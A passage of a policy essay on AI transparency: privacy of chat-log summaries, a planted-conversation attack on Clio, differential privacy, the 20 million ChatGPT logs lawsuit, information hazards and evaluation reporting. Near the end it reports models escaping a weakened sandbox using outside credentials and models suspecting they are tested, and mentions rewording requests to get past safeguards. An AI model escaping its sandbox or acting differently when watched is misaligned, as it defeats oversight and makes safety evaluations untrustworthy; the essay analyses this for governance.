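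The pilot also shows that researchers who cannot read the conversations have trouble telling whether their questions work. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the summary will include faults that never occurred and make ordinary use look alarming. Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. The researchers had practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked there failed on the real data because people use WildChat more casually than Claude. An auditor relying on a developer's summaries would have the same difficulty and more reason to worry about it.

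All these studies also leave out most business use. Companies that build products or run agents at scale often connect to a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model directly. Neither Anthropic's pilot nor the OpenAI study covered API customers, so they provide little evidence about what agents do inside companies.

### Do the summaries leak?

Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before the researchers received it. They edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of clusters in each study, including descriptions of how users had got past safeguards. Anthropic then gave the data to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They failed to identify anyone, but they connected one cluster to a popular open-source project from its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise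 the minimum group size substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success in *CLIOPATRA*, where they attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They mixed invented medical conversations with real public chats, planted some conversations of their own, and tried to learn a target's illness from the summaries. When they already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases and were almost never wrong when they gave an answer. The automated leak check missed major leaks.

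Anthropic considers an attack through planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the gain. It argues that an outsider wouldn't know the study's question or dates beforehand, and that the planted conversations would have to end up in a random sample and get past the human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers, or people they know, could know both the question and the dates, and that the Imperial audit didn't consider this.

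The 65% is a best case for the attacker, who knew the system's settings and had a list of possible diseases. The share fell in larger collections of chats. The experiment exposes a weakness in minimum group sizes, which protect people only if the other members of the group are real and independent. It isn't evidence that anyone has stolen a secret from the real system. An audit that finds no problems is also reassuring only to the extent that its assumptions about who might attack are sound.

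### Differential privacy and the count of two

Differential privacy, the limit on one person's influence over a published result, does not depend on guessing what an attacker knows. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a procedure that involves some randomness and produces a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

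Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The left side is the probability of getting a result in S when the data include what the person really typed. The right side is the probability of such a result when that person's data are missing or different. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the two may be. At ε = 0 they are equal, so the result reveals nothing about the person but also nothing about anyone else. At ε = 1, one probability can be at most 2.72 times the other. Suppose a snoop put the odds that a colleague had asked a chatbot about bankruptcy at 1 to 100. Seeing the result could raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 100, whatever else the snoop knew.

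Developers usually draw the random noise for a count from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Suppose a developer counts the users who asked for help with their taxes last month. Each user counts once, however often they asked, so one person can change the count by at most 1. With noise scaled to that maximum change, the probability that the published number is off by more than t is exp(−εt). For ε = 1 and t = 3, this is exp(−3), or about one in twenty.

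An error of 3 doesn't matter when the true count is 40,000, but when the true count is 2, the published number will usually fall between −1 and 5, and a reader can hardly tell it from zero. Suppose a regulator looking for users who tried to make a nerve agent treats any published number of 2 or more as a warning. Even when nobody has tried, noise alone will produce such a number about 7% of the time. Across 1,000 categories of rare misuse with no users in them, the regulator would get about 68 false alarms.

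A larger ε would reduce the noise, but the difficulty comes from the privacy guarantee itself. A published count that revealed whether one dangerous user existed would also reveal whether one patient with a rare disease existed.

If a developer counts messages instead of people, and one person might send 500, the noise has to be 500 times as large to hide that person, which makes the counts less accurate. Each further release about the same people also weakens their privacy, because the epsilons add up. Twelve monthly counts at ε = 1 give someone who appears in all of them a guarantee of only ε = 12, under which the published counts can be about 163,000 times as likely with that person's data as without it. A claim of differential privacy means little unless the developer also publishes epsilon and what counts as one person's contribution.

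OpenAI adds this kind of noise to Signals, its regular publication of ChatGPT usage figures. The October 2026 edition, *Signals individual data*, covers messages from individual accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. The method is harder to apply to text, as Tamkin and colleagues had found. *Urania* (2025) introduced a differentially private way to summarise conversations, described in the paper as the first. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) tests a similar method, in which the model that writes a summary receives only some public keywords and a noisy group size. Because the model never receives the conversations, it cannot repeat what someone typed, but a summary built from keywords can't give an auditor much detail.

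### The rare dangerous user

Clio adds no noise, but it also misses rare cases because its minimum group size removes small clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

One such case led to lawsuits in 2026. On 10 February Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content. It did not tell the police because it judged that the material did not meet its own standard of an imminent and credible risk. Van Rootselaar later used a second account. British Columbia's government, a school district and others are suing OpenAI. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter regretting that nobody had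 alerted the authorities.

OpenAI already had this user's record, and staff or software had already flagged the account, though no published statistic could have identified the user to a regulator. The open question was what the company should do next, and a regulator could learn about such decisions without seeing any user's name. It could ask how many accounts the developer closed for violence, how many of those it reported to the police, and under what rule. It could then have someone read a sample of the unreported cases. No one can know whether such a check would have changed the decision about this account.

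### Twenty million conversations as evidence

The largest known dispute over chat logs is about copyright. The New York Times, other newspapers and many authors are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule of US law that allows some copying without consent. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original, so the newspapers wanted to see what ChatGPT tells people.

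In May 2025 the New York Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the news organisations asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, or 0.5% of the logs it had kept. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the 20 million by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

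Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused in November 2025. She reasoned that conversations without any copied news still bear on fair use because they can show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that she also found the logs relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated its evidence.

OpenAI objected that the order invaded the privacy of people uninvolved in the lawsuit. The sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in full. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found them sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of the logs, OpenAI had removed identifying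 details, and a protective order limited what the parties could do with the evidence. OpenAI complied, with access controls intended to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

Stein also distinguished the users from people whose phones were tapped, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. Contextual integrity gives that argument little support. The vet who asked about her licence chose to tell a chatbot, but that doesn't mean she agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read her question. Some users object even to readers much closer to OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies review conversations without consent. Legal compulsion is a familiar transmission principle, though, and courts often order third parties to produce private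 records. The better defence of the ruling is that the plaintiffs needed the evidence and the safeguards limited the harm.

The next question under structured transparency is whether the newspapers could have got their answer from less data. Stein held that courts don't have to choose the least intrusive method. A keyword search would have been too narrow for the fair-use question, but the two sides might have agreed on categories, used software to sort all 20 million conversations, and let lawyers read a few thousand. That would have required them to trust whoever ran the software. In July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, and a lawyer for eight of them accused the company of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search its own data (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI denied misrepresenting anything and opposed sanctions that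 could bar it from relying on the 20 million conversations itself (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

Wang had also ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million output logs from before the company installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). At the start of November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

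### Researchers with a legal right to ask

The newspapers got the logs because they were suing, and the three research groups got their summaries because Anthropic invited them. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives researchers another way to get data from a company. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. If the coordinator approves the researcher and the project, it orders the company to give access.

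| | Anthropic's pilot | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the researchers | Anthropic | The coordinator, which checks their independence, funding and data security |
| What they may study | Questions they propose, after Anthropic's legal and privacy review | Systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them |
| What they receive | Summaries and counts | Data the project needs, which can include individual records in a secure setting |
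| How the company can object | It can decline to take part | It can ask for changes if it lacks the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and must suggest an alternative |
| Publication | Allowed | Required, free of charge |

The rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. Article 40 solves the main problem with a voluntary programme, which is that a developer can stop inviting people whose findings it dislikes. But it fits chatbots poorly. It covers only platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law defines a platform as a service that spreads users' material to the public, which a private chatbot conversation doesn't do. A chatbot's search function fits the law more easily.

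Even with a better legal fit, a coordinator would have to be stricter about chat logs than about social media, because chatbot users did not expect any human to read their conversations, whereas many of the social media posts that researchers study were already public.

### Who can justify which records

Aggregates are enough for the public, journalists and most lawmakers. These groups need to know what people use models for, how often safeguards fail and whether either is changing, and the numbers involved are usually large enough to remain useful with noise added to protect privacy. Most researchers can also work from aggregates if they can choose the questions and someone independent checks that the categories match the conversations.

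The best reason for an auditor to see conversations is that somebody has to read a sample to find safeguard failures. The sample can be far smaller than 20 million. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a safeguard failure, a random sample of 3,000 would miss the problem only one time in twenty. The auditor could read the sample on the developer's own computers, after software had removed names, and take away only notes and counts. A secure enclave could restrict the work further. A random sample is nearly useless for rarer failures, so the auditor should also read conversations that the classifiers flagged and conversations from accounts that the developer closed. Researchers can make a similar case when their question depends on how people phrase things, but an independent body should approve their access.

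Sharing records that identify users is harder to justify, because the recipient learns who said what. Police can justify obtaining them for a named suspect with a legal order, and a developer can justify sending them unasked when someone's life seems to be in danger. A regulator needs them when it investigates how a developer treated a particular user. In September 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over records of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT. These cases don't justify giving a regulator continuous access to everyone's conversations in case one turns out to matter. Nearly all of those users would be innocent, and people who expected officials to read their conversations would stop asking about their drinking or debts.

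Identified records can also reach more people than the first recipient intended. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI asked a California court to keep the conversations quoted in the complaints under seal. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, citing the public's right to see court records. She let the parties hide only working instructions for weapons and one name, and told them to negotiate over what to black out in the full logs, Infobae reports. A protective order keeps the newspapers' 20 million conversations out of public view, but it wouldn't automatically cover a conversation that a lawyer quoted in an argument to the judge.

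## How dual-use information differs from personal data and trade secrets

When Judge Corley opened the Tumbler Ridge complaints to the public, she let the parties hide one name and some working instructions for weapons. The name is personal data, and hiding it protects one person. The instructions are dual-use information because they could help police prevent an attack or help an attacker carry one out. Hiding them protects potential victims who can't be identified in advance. In a lawsuit about training methods, OpenAI would probably have asked her to seal trade secrets too, which would have protected the company.

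Companies tend to call all of this material "sensitive", but it needs different kinds of protection.

| Question | Personal data | Trade secrets | Dual-use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a bad release? | The person it describes | The company that owns the secret | Mostly strangers |
| Can consent justify the flow? | Often, if that person gives it | Yes, if the company gives it | No |
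| Does removing identities help? | Yes, though seldom completely | Rarely | No |
| Does the harm depend on the recipient's skill? | Only a little | Yes | Yes, heavily |
| Does the sensitivity fade? | Slowly or never | Usually | Quickly for a patched flaw, perhaps never for a pathogen |
| Can anyone undo a release? | No, but the law can limit some uses | Partly, through the courts | No |

A developer has a good reason to protect its own training method, because it loses sales if the method leaks. If it leaks a method of attack, most of the harm falls on people who have never dealt with the developer. This is one reason to involve a regulator even when the developer means well. Some trade secrets are also dual-use. For example, the design of a safety classifier helps people get past the classifier.

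Consent can justify sharing information when whoever gives it is the one the disclosure could harm. A vet who asked a chatbot about her licence could agree to let a researcher read the conversation, and a developer can license its data filter to another company. But dual-use information could help someone make a pathogen, and nobody can consent on behalf of everyone it might infect.

Misusing personal data takes little skill, since any neighbour could use someone's private conversation against them. A trade secret is valuable only to a rival that can use it, and a description of an enormous training run is of little use to a company without the computers to carry one out. Dual-use information also requires a capable recipient to cause harm, so any decision to release it has to account for the number and ability of likely attackers.

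Dual-use information varies more than personal data or trade secrets in how fast its sensitivity fades. A software flaw loses most of its danger once everyone has installed the patch, but a recipe for a pathogen can become more dangerous as the equipment for following it improves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Information Hazards* (2011) that the genomes of several deadly viruses were already public while machines for making DNA were becoming better and easier to get.

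Once personal data, trade secrets or dual-use information have leaked, nobody can recall the copies. A court can still order a rival to stop using a stolen trade secret and pay for the damage, and the law can forbid an employer to act on a leaked diagnosis. Someone planning a terrorist attack will ignore such orders and laws, so protection for dual-use information has to come before its release.

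### Why privacy tools leave the danger in place

Differential privacy hides information that depends on any one person and is meant to preserve general facts. A hospital could use it to publish that a drug fails in one patient in ten, because removing any one patient would barely change the figure.

A working method of attack is also a general fact. Suppose 10,000 users discover the same way of rewording a request to get past a safeguard, and the developer publishes a differentially private list of common phrasings. Readers couldn't tell whether any given user had tried the wording, but they would learn it, and it would work for all of them. If only one user had found it, the noise added for privacy would probably keep it off the list, but only because it was rare.

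Someone therefore has to judge dual-use information by its content, asking what a reader could do with it.

### Bostrom's information hazards

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His long list includes risks to companies' intellectual property and the risk of embarrassment. Three of his types matter most for dual-use information:

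- Data hazard: specific details create the risk, as with the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- Idea hazard: a general idea is enough, because a well-prepared reader can work out the details. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible.
- Attention hazard: the information is already public, but pointing to it makes it more dangerous. Attackers have countless options, and experts who worry publicly about one of them shorten the search.

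In the case of the developer whose model helped with a pathogen, the biology in the model's answer is a data hazard. The discovery that rewording a request can defeat the safeguard is an idea hazard, and a press release naming the pathogen would create an attention hazard. Deleting the answer from the transcript would remove only the data hazard.

Taken alone, idea and attention hazards could justify hiding almost anything, including the fact that the safeguard failed, but Bostrom doesn't go that far. He set out to catalogue the harms without weighing them against the benefits, and he thinks the best response to a hazard is often to ignore it. He also warns that clumsy secrecy attracts attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

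### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to weigh the help that published research gives attackers against the help it gives defenders. The paper responded to an argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics said that attackers could build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the model to prepare. These arguments came from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that they held for AI.

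Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and wouldn't otherwise have had it. It therefore makes the most difference to people of middling ability, who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight helps people who are already close to making the discovery, whereas finished code helps people with much less skill.

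The gain to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, whether a remedy exists and how easily it can spread. Software does well on all three, since a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and computers can install it automatically. Locks do worse. When a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings in 2003, the only complete remedy was to stop using such systems. Some viruses have no vaccine, and a blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium doesn't help anyone build better protection against a nuclear attack.

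Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help attackers more often than publishing software flaws does. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals have already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices.

Their argument rests on examples and reasoning from 2020 and concerns research papers rather than test results. By the same reasoning, a repair makes the wording of the pathogen transcript safer to publish, because the developer can change its classifier centrally, much as a software maker patches a flaw. The biology is no safer to publish after the repair because, like a virus with no vaccine, it has no comparable fix.

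They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. Every team could use that excuse, so researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

### A rule for release

Their argument suggests a simple rule, which is to release information if

B > N × p × H

B is the benefit to defenders. N is the number of attackers who could use the information and don't already have it, p is how much the release raises each one's chance of success, and H is the harm from one success.

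Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in billing software that many hospitals use. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Before a patch exists | After a 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to defenders (B) | $10 million | $8 million |
| Capable attackers (N) | 200 | 300 |
| Added chance of success for each (p) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harm from one success (H) | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected harm (N × p × H) | $40 million | $6 million |
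| Decision | Withhold | Publish |

Publishing at once would let hospitals switch off the affected feature but would cause about ten extra successful attacks. After 90 days, most hospitals have installed the patch. There are more capable attackers by then, but few of them gain anything, and other programmers can still learn from the mistake.

The rule also applies to what the developer releases. Suppose another 1,000 people couldn't use a written description but could run a ready-made attack program. Even after the embargo, a 0.1% added chance for each of them would add $4 million in expected harm. The total of $10 million would exceed the $8 million benefit unless the program also helped defenders. If it didn't, the developer should publish the description and withhold the program.

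Each recipient needs a separate calculation. If the developer tells only the software company during the embargo, and there is a 1% chance that the warning leaks to all 200 attackers, the expected harm is $400,000, which is small compared with the benefit of getting the patch.

Now suppose the information is a way to make a pathogen more dangerous. Let B be $1 billion, N 50, p 0.1% and H $1 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, and an embargo doesn't reduce it if nobody develops a treatment in the meantime. Even if the estimate of harm were ten times too high, the developer should still withhold the information. The hospital decision is more sensitive to the estimates. If the added chance after the embargo were 1% instead of 0.5%, the expected harm would be $12 million and publishing the description would be a mistake. Real estimates will be at least this uncertain, so a developer should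 show how much its estimates could change before its decision would change.

### Bird flu and nuclear secrets

Biologists faced a decision of this kind in 2011. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread between people. That September, Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious among ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

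In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, voted unanimously against full publication. It wanted the journals to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the board's main reason was that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk. The board had no legal authority over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. There was also a case for publishing. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though not all in the same one, so these strains may have been evolving in that direction anyway.

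The journals agreed in principle to cut the details if the government found a way to send the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. Experts who met in February 2012 decided that this was impractical, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. In March the board changed its advice after considering revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. The US National Institutes of Health agreed in April, but the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, as CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

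The compromise of publishing a summary and keeping the full text confidential was a form of structured transparency. It failed partly because nobody had built the confidential channel beforehand. Even if it had worked, it could have protected only the data, because Fouchier had already revealed the idea in Malta.

US law is much stricter about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design or make them counts as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, though its author said he had used only public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

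Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning supports strict secrecy about bomb-making, because detailed knowledge of it helps attackers far more than defenders. But secrecy laws can obstruct safety testing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that someone who prompted a model into working out classified nuclear information could face criminal penalties, though the legal question is new. A tester might therefore have to break the law to find out whether a model is dangerous.

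### Software flaws and model capabilities

The 90 days in the hospital example come from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of warning a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes 90 days as the industry norm, with a possible extension of 30. The deadline pressures the maker to fix the flaw, which it might otherwise ignore as long as nobody else knew about it.

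US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must have policies for receiving such reports. *FLARE-AI* (2026) cites studies that found that disclosure by outsiders improves security and greatly speeds up patching. But an earlier study that Landolt and colleagues cite found no clear statistical sign that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better.

Coordinated disclosure works when attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker patches it before they discover it, and users install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Landolt and colleagues report that the time from a patch to a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours, while software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw in their own systems. In the hospital example, p would then stay high for weeks after the patch came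 out.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a similar system for reporting dangerous capabilities in AI models. A finder, such as a developer or an auditor, discovers one and reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes serious ones to defenders, such as agencies, other developers and companies that make DNA to order.

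In one of its imagined cases, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US cybersecurity agency, which confirms the result. The developer tightens its security, and the agencies use the model to find and patch the weaknesses. A year later a hostile country has a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

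This outcome depends on the weaknesses being patchable. A developer can't simply repair a capability as it would a software flaw, because rivals will probably build models with the same ability, and secrecy helps only until they do. In the proposal's second case, about a freely available tool for biological design, governments have the more modest aim of tracking progress and gradually developing countermeasures. Developers also told the government little when they could avoid it, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists fear of leaks among their reasons. In 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had required some reports. Two years after the proposal, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranked better sharing of vulnerabilities and incidents as the second most important item on its agenda, and found that organisations still mostly learned from them in isolation.

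In Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws before any public release. Mozilla reportedly used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

Landolt and colleagues modelled this choice as a game in which a developer can release a model to everyone, to defenders first or to nobody. Giving both sides a better model didn't help the defenders overall. An attacker needs only a working attack, while a defender must write a patch, test it and wait for people to install it. Giving defenders the model first cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with public release. When there were two flaws to fix, the best head start was 24 weeks.

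The figure of 24 weeks deserves little weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated the estimates of what each model could do by simulating a panel of five experts. The game also assumes that no attacker gets the new model early through a leak or theft. The general finding, that defenders gain from being ahead of attackers and not from better models as such, depends less on the exact numbers.

### California's sorting rule

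*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* offers a simpler guide that doesn't require anyone to estimate probabilities. Bommasani and colleagues sort information as follows:

- General risks: publish them, especially if other models have already shown them.
- Specific vulnerabilities: first warn the people who can fix them, then disclose more widely.
- Facts that competitors already know: publish them, because this costs the developer little.
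- Sensitive commercial information: give it to the government, if the government can keep it secure.

Privacy is rarely a concern, because most of what advocates of disclosure want published describes no individual. They make exceptions for a company's internal training data and detailed records of use. They also think developers disclose so little now that most could publish more without giving up any security or competitive advantage.

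In the pathogen transcript, the safeguard's failure counts as a general risk, and the wording that got past it is a specific vulnerability. The biology in the model's answer fits none of the list's categories. The rule for specific vulnerabilities assumes that someone can fix the problem and that wider disclosure will follow. Bommasani and colleagues rely here on a comparison with computer security, which Shevlane and Dafoe warn against using too freely. The list needs another category for dangerous details with no adequate defence, which should stay with a few vetted people until such a defence exists.

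A general risk can also be hard to separate from a specific vulnerability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share, even where testing for those capabilities is a matter of common interest. A developer could publish the test score without the method, but then readers couldn't tell how hard the testers had tried to draw those capabilities out.

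### When "dual-use" means embarrassing

A developer could also call a finding dual-use because it makes the company look bad, and outsiders who can't see the finding couldn't refute the label. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings need protection. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists reputational damage among companies' concerns about reporting to the government. That concern is a motive for misusing the label, but it isn't evidence that any developer has done so.

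Bostrom also cites evidence that publicity can make people less frank. One study found that members of the committee that sets US interest rates voiced less dissent after the Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. This supports keeping some discussions confidential, but a developer can openly give frankness as the reason, without claiming that the discussions would help terrorists.

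To test the claim under the release rule, the developer should be able to say which attackers the passage would help, what it would add to what they could find elsewhere, and which repair has to be finished before publication. If a repair is on the way, the secrecy should have an end date. A statement such as "The safeguard failed in four tests out of ten, and we released the model anyway" is embarrassing but gives attackers little help. It might show them which product to try, which is a reason to delay publication until the developer has fixed the safeguard, but hardly a reason to withhold the statement permanently.

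Someone independent still has to read the hidden passage. That person needs enough expertise to judge it and no stake in the result, and most candidates meet only one of these conditions. The developer's safety staff have the expertise but work for the company. An auditor may depend on the developer for its next contract. A judge can read a document in private but would need expert help. Government testers can keep secrets and often have the expertise, but a security agency might want to keep a software flaw secret so it can use the flaw itself.

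The bird flu board is a useful model because its members read the full manuscripts and made their votes public. A similar panel for AI could state whether the withheld material was dangerous and whether the public summary left out anything important. Its members wouldn't always agree, as the board's 12 to 6 vote shows, and the panel would need power that the board lacked to make its conclusions binding on developers.

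## Evaluation results, internal use and the public report

An evaluation leaves a record with several layers, from a one-line verdict down to full transcripts, and a developer can release some layers without the others. One example is a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026. The test checked whether the model would break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the main results. The layers of such a record are:

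- Verdict: the developer's conclusion. Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.
- Score: the measured result, with its margin of error. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.
- Test conditions: the set-up, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the behaviour. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, and the model could solve most scenarios only by escaping.
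- Task set: the questions or scenarios themselves. There were more than 1,800.
- Transcripts: the full record of what the model did in each scenario.
- Known safeguard failures: weaknesses in real protections that the test exposed, such as a way out that would also work on the sandboxes the company uses every day.

Each layer is useful to different people and carries a different risk.

| Layer | What the public gains | What a regulator gains | What an auditor gains | Main risk of publishing it |
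|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The developer's own view of the risk | A claim to hold the developer to | A claim to check | False reassurance |
| Score | A comparison with earlier models | A sign that a risk threshold is near | A check on whether the data support the verdict | Attackers learn which model is most useful |
| Test conditions | A sense of how far to trust the score | Evidence of whether the developer tried hard enough | A set-up to repeat or vary | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities |
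| Task set | A few samples that show what the test covers | Evidence that the test fits the risk | A check on whether the questions are sound | Later models learn the answers |
| Transcripts | Little beyond short excerpts | Evidence for an investigation | Scoring mistakes, and behaviour the score misses | Dangerous details and ways past safeguards |
| Known safeguard failures | Whether something failed and whether it is fixed | How severe the failure was and how many users had access | A check on the repair | Attackers use the weakness first |

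### Verdicts and scores

Readers can't easily check a published verdict on a model's safety. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, and said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). If testers found one every 330 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, so the result can't rule out that rate. A few hundred determined attackers could put in 1,000 hours in a day. The result also depends on the testers' skill, which a count of hours doesn't measure.

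A score needs a margin of error for the same reason. In the sandbox test, Claude Opus 5.5 went outside in 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If each of the 1,800 scenarios is a separate trial, chance alone would typically move either figure by about 0.4 percentage points, so the test can't show which model is safer. The older models did much worse, at 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, and chance can't explain gaps that large.

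Readers also need the raw numbers because a developer can describe one result in several ways. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 publicly known software flaws its models could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Anthropic could describe the difference as a gain of 8.3 percentage points, 10% more flaws found, or 44% fewer flaws missed. All three are correct, but the last sounds more impressive (or alarming) than the first.

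### Test conditions and the effort to draw out an ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or only one attempt. Safeguards can also hide an ability. Anthropic switched off Opus 5.5's safeguards for the test on software flaws. With them on, the model might have scored low because it refused many of the tasks.

Some models can also tell that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% may therefore be too low, and someone who saw only the score wouldn't know that.

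Attackers gain almost nothing from reading this kind of caveat, or from knowing the number of attempts, the hours spent, the tools the model had or whether its safeguards were on. But a reader could copy the exact prompts that drew out a dangerous ability, so a public report can describe the testing effort and the developer can share the prompts only with an auditor.

### Leaked test questions

Once test questions are public, they often end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can answer 40% of them without having seen them before. If 50 questions leak and the model memorises the answers, it gets those 50 right plus 40% of the other 150, and its score rises to 55%. A leak makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, since it may have learned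 to refuse only the requests on the list.

Outsiders can seldom tell how much overlap between training data and tests affects a model's scores. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reported this overlap. In Anthropic's test on software flaws, too, a model could score well partly by remembering the flaws, which were already public, unless the testers used only flaws published after its training data ended.

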